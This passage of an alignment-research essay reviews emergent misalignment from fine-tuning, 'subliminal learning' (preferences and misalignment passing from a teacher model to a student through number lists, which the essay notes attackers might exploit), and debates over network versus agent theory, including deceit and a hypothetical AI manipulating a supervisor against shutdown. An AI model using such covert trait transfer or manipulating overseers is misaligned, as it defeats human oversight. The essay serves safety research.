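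No single direction accounted for misalignment across training datasets. In Olmo, the direction that separated harmful from harmless answers after training on medical advice was nearly unrelated to the one after training on insecure code. Subtracting the medical model's own direction reduced its harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while subtracting the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%.

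These results count against the idea that fine-tuning swaps in one evil character who behaves the same everywhere. They count less against a version in which context determines how strongly the character comes through, as with the chatbot whose agent model changes with its instructions. That version is harder to refute, but it predicts less unless someone specifies beforehand which contexts matter. The distance measure identifies those contexts, so it supplies some of the predictions that the persona account doesn't.

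*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks a judge to predict misalignment from the training data. Its instructions tell the judge to rate how far the examples teach a coherent misaligned character, whether the bad behaviour is competent rather than random, and whether it reflects a broad attitude or a slip on one topic. The input is at the training level, but the judge has to think about it in agent-level terms such as character and attitude.

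### A preference passed on through numbers

A judge of this kind could not have foreseen the other surprise, because the training data contained nothing for it to notice. Cloud and colleagues discovered what they call *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely follow:

1. A model, the teacher, gets an instruction such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
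2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training on a teacher model's lists, a student model often names the teacher's favourite animal. Nief and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10,000 lists. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% when it was trained and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt, which names the model and its maker. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in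 GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, but for only a few animals in Qwen. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen for several more.

An agent-level observer who read the training data would infer only that the model is willing to continue lists of numbers. The persona account leads to the same prediction, since any character might write those lists. An observer who knew about the teacher's instruction might suspect something, but could not explain how a love of wolves gets into a list like "412, 533, 654".

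To make a related dataset, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. GPT-4o became misaligned when fine-tuned on these lists, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The persona account might explain this, because the lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from which a reader could have guessed at the character behind them. But the teacher and the student were also copies of one model, which is the condition for subliminal learning, so the numbers might have passed on the trait even without their associations. Someone could test this by removing the suggestive numbers, or by training a different model on the same lists.

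### One small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about their effect for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. If the teacher has taken one small step away from those weights, then one small step of training on the teacher's outputs does not move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are.

The proof is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be the change that made the teacher love wolves. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, then a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

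$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta_T$$

Multiplying by $\Delta_T$ shows whether the two changes point in similar directions:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away. The teacher's change came from a step that reduced its own loss $L_T$, which here measures how little it loves wolves, so $\Delta_T = -\eta_T \nabla L_T$. The student's step therefore changes that loss by about

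$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The student's love of wolves rises or stays the same, although its training involved only numbers.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student are copies of a network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 0. The preference for wolves equals $u$, and the answer to one number prompt is $u + 2v$. Training the teacher to love wolves moves its $u$ to 1, so its answer to the number prompt rises from 0 to 1. The student is then trained to match that answer. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent moves the student's $u$ by 0.1 and its $v$ by 0.2, so it now likes wolves a little. If it keeps training on this one prompt, it stops at $u = 0.2$. If it also has to match the teacher on a second prompt, whose answer is $u - v$, the only solution is $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, the teacher's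 weights.

Now suppose a student from another model is trained on the same number lists, and its answer to the first prompt starts at $-u + 2v$. Raising that answer to 1 pushes $u$ down, so this student comes to like wolves less. The numbers carry information about the teacher's weights, and only a student with the same weights is sure to decode it correctly, so the effect can't be predicted from what the lists are about.

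The theorem covers very little of a real training run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it evaluates everything at the shared starting weights, and doesn't guarantee that the alignment lasts once the student has moved. The paper reports that the alignment does last in a small test case, where a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that nobody trains. The student learns to copy only those extra outputs, on inputs of random noise, and ends up recognising digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to this case. The student's extra outputs and digit outputs share the earlier layers, so training on the extra outputs changes the digit outputs too.

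The theorem also allows the student's movement to be zero. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured how much of a teacher's trait passes to its student. Students that copied the extra outputs recognised digits nearly as well as their teachers, until the teachers had moved too far from the starting weights for the approximation to hold. Other students could copy only the ordinary digit outputs, and the hidden trait was a tendency to confuse trousers with sandals in a separate clothing task. Small convolutional networks picked up none of this tendency, and a narrow network of a simpler type picked up about 41% as much as its teacher had. So a forecaster needs to know how much of the teacher's change shows in the outputs the student copies.

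### Which traits transfer, and to whom

We can't tell from the theorem which preferences will transfer in a language model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a circuit-level answer. The average difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats" is called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model's activations has roughly the same effect as the instruction. The student's activations shift in a similar direction during training, and undoing the shift removes more than half of its new preference.

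Researchers could use steering vectors to forecast which animal preferences a student model would learn. For 16 animals, they measured how well the vector alone could change the original model's favourite animal, and compared that with what a student later learned. In Qwen the correlation was 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs the vector had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences. Peacocks were an exception: the vector worked well, but students learned the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a looser match in a different model, where students' activations shifted in a direction fairly similar to the teacher's but moved only 26% of the way along it.

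Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complicated it can be. With Qwen's standard introduction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", the preference for wolves transferred best at rank 32 and hardly at all at rank 2 or 512, and adjusting all the weights removed the effect. Without that introduction, a student trained with it mentioned wolves in only about 13% of its answers. Llama 3.1 showed no effect at any rank. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact.

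Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning in a small model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all its weights with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues thought would not work. More importantly, they tested whether the teacher and student need to be the same model. Cloud and colleagues had not found transfer between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

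| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, different order of original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

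Transfer between different models is therefore weak but not absent. Only the first row meets the theorem's condition when the fine-tuning begins. The theorem doesn't cover the other rows, so it doesn't rule out transfer in them. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged their language skills, so transfer may be weaker in practice.

Tang and colleagues also found a result that could support a content-based account. They generated lists by drawing numbers at random, matching only how often each number appeared in the teacher's lists. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Part of the signal is therefore which numbers the teacher produces most often, though nobody would recognise this as a preference for an animal.

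A teacher model's preference is sometimes a poor guide to how strongly its students will pick it up. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to love bears using invented documents, then trained students to match the teachers' next-word probabilities. When the statement about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher was about as fond of bears, but its students picked up much less of the preference. Two teachers with the same agent model can therefore pass on different amounts of the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) calls this a hard-to-predict form of generalisation and notes that attackers might exploit it.

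### The two cases side by side

| | Emergent misalignment | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No level foresaw the first result. Afterwards, activations in the original model predicted which questions would draw harmful answers | The theorem predicts where the student can't move away from the teacher. Steering vectors predict which preferences transfer |
| Explanation | Agent level for the control with requested code, circuit level for the features behind it, training level for why the lesson spreads | Training level, with the steering vector as the internal carrier |
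| Remedy | Add correct examples, make the request explicit, or subtract a feature | Use a student from a different base model, which weakens the effect. Filtering the text is not enough |

The agent level did best where the training examples showed someone's conduct. It explained why the same code had different effects after different requests. That explanation also suggests a remedy, since a developer who needs a model to write insecure code can say so in the training prompts. The agent level failed where the examples showed no conduct. The training level did well with the numbers, for which it has an exact theorem that covers a narrow case, but predicting the result of the insecure-code experiment required knowing which general patterns GPT-4o already had. The circuit level made the most specific forecasts in both cases, but in each case researchers looked for the relevant feature or vector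 only after someone had found the behaviour.

Developers should therefore check training data from another model in two ways. They can ask what sort of character would write the examples, as the judge in *Alignment Forecasting* does. This might catch insecure code, but it would miss the problem in the lists of numbers, so they would also have to ask which model wrote the data, what that model had learned, and whether it started from the same weights as the model being trained.

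## Whether network theory could replace agent theory in alignment research

A developer uses both agent theory and network theory when asking what sort of character would write the training data and which model's weights produced that data. Some alignment researchers want to build mainly on network theory, others mainly on agent theory, and a third group thinks each needs the other.

### Starting from networks

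The forum post *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues for network theory. The sharp left turn is Nate Soares's scenario in which AI systems become much more capable and the shallow habits that kept them well behaved stop working. Techniques that developers had found by trial and error would then fail when they were most needed. This worry motivates much of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. The post accepts that the scenario is possible but recommends preparing for it with a science of deep learning instead.

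The more researchers assume about future AI systems, the more they can prove and test, but the more likely they are to be wrong. According to the post, the assumption that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023 is too strong, while the assumption that they will be "agents of some kind" is too weak, because it is hard to align a system while knowing almost nothing about how it works. The post recommends assuming that they will be neural networks. This is meant to be safer than assuming that they will maximise expected utility, since people disagree about whether that will ever describe them well.

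One of the post's examples is the quantization model. On this account, a network learns many separate skills, roughly in order of how much each one lowers the loss, and their usefulness falls off as a power law. Suppose that the $k$th skill lowers the loss by $k^{-1.1}$. After the network has learned $n$ skills, the loss that remains is

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-1.1} \approx 10\,n^{-0.1}$$

Learning ten times as many skills therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.79, which is the kind of scaling law developers observe. The post concludes that a sudden late jump in intelligence is unlikely, because if a small set of skills were enough for general intelligence, those skills would be so useful that the network would learn them early.

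But "useful" here means useful for lowering the training loss. Recognising a test, for example, might barely help a model predict the next word, so the model could learn this skill late even if it matters a great deal. The post presents the quantization model as a plausible hypothesis and notes that other researchers have contested findings of this kind.

The post's best argument concerns inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers trained it for. Inner alignment failed in the CoinRun agent, which learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. The problem comes from building AI by training, so a theory of which solutions training favours could address it directly, while a general theory of agents is of little help with it. The post concedes that network theory can't determine which goals would be good to give an AI system.

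The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a more detailed programme along these lines. It compares current practice to trial and error, with developers "hoping the attractor we hit is the one we want". An attractor is a state that training tends to settle into. AISI wants to find the few quantities that distinguish one attractor from another, and then monitor them efficiently enough to intervene during training. But it wants to use network theory to learn about goals, not to replace them. One of its open questions is whether training passes through phases in which a network has different internal objectives, and whether researchers could reconstruct those objectives from saved checkpoints, gradients and data.

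### Starting from agents

A reply to the forum post objects that neural networks may not be the last kind of AI. An aligned transformer might design a successor that is a hand-coded search program, or one that learns by the rule human brains use. What people care about would have to survive that change too. A theory of agents might still apply to the successor, which a theory of gradient descent wouldn't cover.

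Alex Altair (2025), who works on agent foundations, defends the field in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. He regards agency as independent of what a system is made of, much as Fodor regarded money. He says that scientists ordinarily observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas with AI people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out which phenomena will follow. One such question is what share of AI systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources. He therefore sees no use for experiments in his present work.

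His model is the theory of computation. He thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have worked it out without inventing the transistor. He also points out that people devised general-purpose programming languages before they built general-purpose computers.

Simon and colleagues start from nearly the same premise but conclude that researchers should run many experiments, because the ingredients of training interact in ways too complicated to work out by thought alone. Altair may not need those experiments if the properties he cares about don't depend on the details, but he would have to show that they don't.

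An anonymous critic replied to Altair that people and current AI models are both partly agents, and that researchers can test a theory of agency on either. If the theory doesn't apply to them, the critic sees little reason to expect it to apply to the first very powerful system. The critic also suspects that computation is a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and that people remember it because it worked. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists struggle to test because its subject is out of experimental reach.

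Altair replied that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. He doesn't have one yet, and after more than three years of work, he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. He also disagreed with Showell's assumption that most people in the field study idealised superintelligent systems.

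One contributor, Cole Wyeth, did report a successful prediction. He had expected language models to predict sequences from the *universal distribution* reasonably well without extra training. This distribution is an idealised account of learning in which a sequence is more likely if a short computer program can produce it. He says the models apparently can predict such sequences, though he calls the evidence loose. The prediction is about how models learn from a prompt, so its success isn't evidence of whether they have goals.

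Fernand0 dismisses the demand for "empirical grounding" as a "meaningless valley of compromise" in the title of one post in the series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*. This has some force for the theorems, since building a computer doesn't make a proof about computation any truer. But engineers don't build neural networks to fit a definition of agency the way they build computers to fit the theory of computation, so someone has to measure whether the definition fits. Even a near fit may not be enough. *Agents are dangerous* derives the danger of power-seeking from the structure of an ideal agent, and says that the effect of having only approximately that structure is "very unclear".

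### Definitions that survive pressure

John Wentworth offers a different defence in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). A rough definition of what we want can work well until something optimises hard for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In a story he retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded total weight and got lumps of steel. An AI system trained to produce whatever people rate as good may likewise learn to produce things that only look good.

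Wentworth thinks that some definitions don't fail in this way. Suppose an engineer worries that a device leaks a secret by radio, and makes sure that the signal has no correlation with the secret. Let the secret $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be $Y = X^2$. The correlation is zero because

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[X^3] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 0$$

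Yet anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret exactly. A better measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

which here is about 0.92 bits out of the secret's 1.58. If the engineer gets this down to zero, receiving the signal never changes the odds of any secret, so no method of analysis can extract anything from it. The engineer doesn't need to know how the adversary thinks or what equipment the adversary owns.

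Wentworth calls a definition of this kind a "True Name", and wants one for goals and optimisers. Researchers could then inspect any trained network for a goal that its developers didn't intend. Even someone who expects every future AI system to be a neural network has a strong reason to study agents, because people who search a network for goals need to know what would count as finding one. Wentworth admits that people sometimes succeed without such definitions. Competition and reputation got manufacturers to make good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times before getting them right, sometimes disastrously. Unlike Altair, he wants experiments as well as proofs before he accepts a definition as a True Name.

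One obvious definition of an agent, a system that maximises a utility function, fails for financial markets. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth recalls trying to describe a financial market as a single agent. An ideal market offers traders no risk-free profit, and coherence arguments seemed to imply that such a system maximises a utility function, which would have made the market much simpler to reason about. But economists had already shown that even ideal markets need not have a utility function.

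For example, a committee of two people, Ann and Bob, might accept a swap only if at least one of them gains and neither loses. Option X is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, Y is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and Z is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob. They won't swap X for Y or Y for X, so a single utility function would have to rate the two equally. They will swap X for Z, so the function would have to rate Z above X, and therefore above Y. But they refuse to swap Y for Z, because Bob would lose, so no single utility function fits their choices. Even so, no series of swaps they accept can leave either of them worse off. The committee still consists of two agents, so this is a reason to revise the definition of an agent rather than to give up on agents.

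### Using both

Simon and colleagues regard the main approaches to understanding deep learning as complementary. They agree with critics of low-level theory that a model's high-level behaviour matters, but see this as a reason to study every level. Another complaint is that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that identifying the right basic objects makes practical questions easier to ask, as the knowledge that matter is made of atoms did for other sciences. Network theory could test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, for example that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. Interpretability in turn gives theorists well-defined phenomena to explain.

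Simon and colleagues also describe findings that weaken the claim that only a theory of agents can hold across architectures. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Larger and better networks also tend to represent things in more similar ways, perhaps because the data share a common structure. A theory of that structure would cover many architectures without referring to goals. Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it, and nobody knows how far it extends.

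AISI's agenda includes a problem that needs both kinds of theory. In *debate*, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people, two systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Theorists can prove results about an *equilibrium*, a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy. In a well-designed debate, honesty would be the best strategy at equilibrium. This agent-level result protects people only if training gets the systems close to the equilibrium, and predicting whether it will requires a theory of training.

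Training doesn't always get there, even in very simple games. Suppose that one player controls a number $x$ and tries to lower the product $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both players use gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, each step gives

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

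So the players move away from the equilibrium at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, they are about 145 times as far from it after 1,000 steps as when they started, and a lower rate only slows them down. AISI asks whether theorists can find a learning rate for debate that guarantees training will reach an honest equilibrium. Recognising this problem requires knowing both the game theory, which explains why the equilibrium matters, and the training equations, which show that training may not reach it.

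### Four steps towards replacement

Suppose that learning theory succeeds completely. Whether it would make agent theory unnecessary depends on four steps:

1. A complete theory of training would give a model's outputs in any situation.
2. Someone would still have to say which outputs count as deceit or power-seeking.
3. That requires a dictionary that translates between the terms of network theory and words such as "deceit".
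4. Writing the dictionary might lead people to keep the old words, revise them or drop them.

| Step | Starting from networks | Starting from agents | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory gives outputs | Accepts it as a distant ideal | Objects that it holds only for the systems the theory covers | Accepts it in principle but wants a less detailed theory |
| 2. Someone labels them | Objects that many harms need no agent-level label | Accepts it and stresses that people's aims for AI are agent-level | Accepts it |
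| 3. A dictionary is needed | Objects that a measured statistic may be enough | Wants definitions of agent-level terms first | Wants to build it from both ends |
| 4. Old words may change | Is open to dropping them | Expects to keep or sharpen them | Expects to keep many of them |

The first step is hard even for neural networks. AISI notes that training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different solutions, such as one that memorises its data and one that generalises. If small differences in the starting weights or data order decide which solution a run reaches, a practical theory may give only the odds of each. A system that rewrites its own weights or code would be harder for any theory to predict, because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, an agent that is part of the world has to reason about itself as something made of parts that can change.

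A defender of network theory can dispute the second step by defining harms in terms of their results. An unauthorised bank transfer is easy to identify without asking what the system wanted, and so is a passed test with wrong arithmetic. Even where people need a word, they may not need a theory that uses it. A doctor can call a mushroom poisonous, and chemists can explain what it does to the liver, although "poisonous" doesn't appear in any law of chemistry. So even though people state their aims for AI as goals, honesty and deference, a theory of goals may not predict anything better than network theory.

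Deceit differs from poison, though, because its usual definition refers to the system's internal state. Two models may write the same false sentence, one by mistake and the other to mislead, and a developer would want to correct them differently. The output alone doesn't show which model is deceiving, so the definition of deceit needs some account of what it means for a network to believe one thing and try to make someone believe another.

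Training a classifier, as people do to tell cats from dogs, could avoid the need for definitions at the third step if people could confidently label the examples. They can't do so for deceit, as Smith and colleagues argued about deception detectors. A definition like those Wentworth wants would let people label the examples, and network theory would have to identify what corresponds to that definition in a network, so both kinds of theory would contribute to the dictionary.

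At the fourth step, physicists kept temperature and dropped caloric, so the history of science doesn't tell us whether a given word will survive. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that some of the words alignment researchers care about most may have no good definition, and focuses on manipulation. If an AI system talked its supervisor out of switching it off, we would call that manipulation, but when an adviser changes someone's mind, we call it counsel.

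The post claims that we tell the two apart with a mistaken idea of free will, in which a person's choices come from the person and have no earlier causes. The better we can model someone, the more clearly we see that their wants depend on their biology and surroundings, and the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really theirs. It then considers several replacements:

- We could compare what the person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI system had done nothing. But simply telling people true facts can change what they want.
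- We could require the system not to care what the person ends up believing. But then it could hardly explain anything difficult, since a good teacher has to care whether the pupil understands.
- We could define an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its steps, and protect people's agency in that sense. But someone who has been brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and pursues them cleverly, would still qualify.

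The post's current guess is that manipulation has no True Name, or none that would help with motivating a future AI system modelled on the human brain. It makes no claim about language models. It also doesn't claim that every concept tied to an observer's limits is useless. Physicists define temperature precisely, for example, even though an observer who knew the speed of every molecule wouldn't need it.

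If the post is right, people who drop the word still have to decide how an AI system should be allowed to influence their opinions. They could let it learn from human judgements of which conversations are good or bad, but the post warns that the system might gradually shift those judgements too. Network theory could perhaps predict such a shift without determining whether it was acceptable.

### Exact predictions and short ones

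Even a perfect network theory could take too much computation to use. Suppose a developer describes a model's situation by 50 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user is in a hurry and whether the last test failed. These facts have $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$, and simulating them all at one second each would take about 36 million years. Exact simulation would also predict each case without summarising them, whereas a statement such as "it cheats when it has no honest way to finish" covers a huge number of cases at once.

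Developers can instead simulate a random sample of situations. If they see no failures in 10,000 runs, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The estimate also holds only if real use resembles the sample, and an attacker will look for situations that the sample missed.

So people need a shorter theory, but it needn't use goals. The distance measure that Li, Dai and colleagues used to forecast harmful answers after fine-tuning takes little computation and doesn't refer to the model's goals. An agent model has an advantage when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps towards it, as when Kasparov's moves can't be predicted but his win can. Researchers should test whether that advantage outweighs the agent model's errors for each kind of system, giving each theory the same amount of computation.

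A short theory also has to be one that people can understand. Some people object that human theories of deep learning aren't worth building because AI systems will soon understand themselves better than researchers do. Simon and colleagues reply that safety will require some human oversight, unless people trust AI systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can follow would help them provide it. Such a theory would also help governments, because it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A regulator may find a description in terms of goals easier to follow than one in terms of activations, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

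### What to fund and study

Someone who wants to start from networks would fund experiments on how training works and on which choices of data, optimiser and architecture make a model more likely to be honest. Experiments are comparatively cheap, and academic physicists and mathematicians already do related work. If powerful AI arrives soon, it will probably consist of neural networks, so the results are likely to apply. The risk is that researchers will learn to predict quantities such as the loss but never the behaviour that worries people.

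Starting from agents would mean paying mathematicians to work for years without a firm deadline. Altair hopes the field might one day have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had. Its own members are cautious about recommending it. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that one more person would do more good by slowing down AI development than by joining the field, although its author is better suited to theory. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) says that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, but that nobody has shown the goal to be unreachable. It proposes looking for a proof that it is, since even a failed attempt might reveal directions that nobody has tried. A proof would also help the field's funders, who now have only its slow progress to judge by.

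People who want both kinds of theory would fund problems that neither group can solve alone, such as whether training reaches the honest equilibrium in debate. AISI lists another such problem, finding guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware developers use, because many theorems about ideal agents concern learners that no computer could run. It cites Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work already combines the two kinds of theory. GreaterWrong's index of posts on *agent foundations* includes her October 2025 lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers and a paper on sequence prediction from April 2026.

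Shah's objection that an agent model needs some reason to hold in new situations also supports joint work. Researchers could train networks with known goals, as Anthropic's auditing team did. One group would then predict the networks' behaviour in new settings from the goals, and another would predict it from the training data. Both groups would have to record their predictions before the tests. The results would show which kind of theory predicts better in which settings, and where combining them works better than using either alone.
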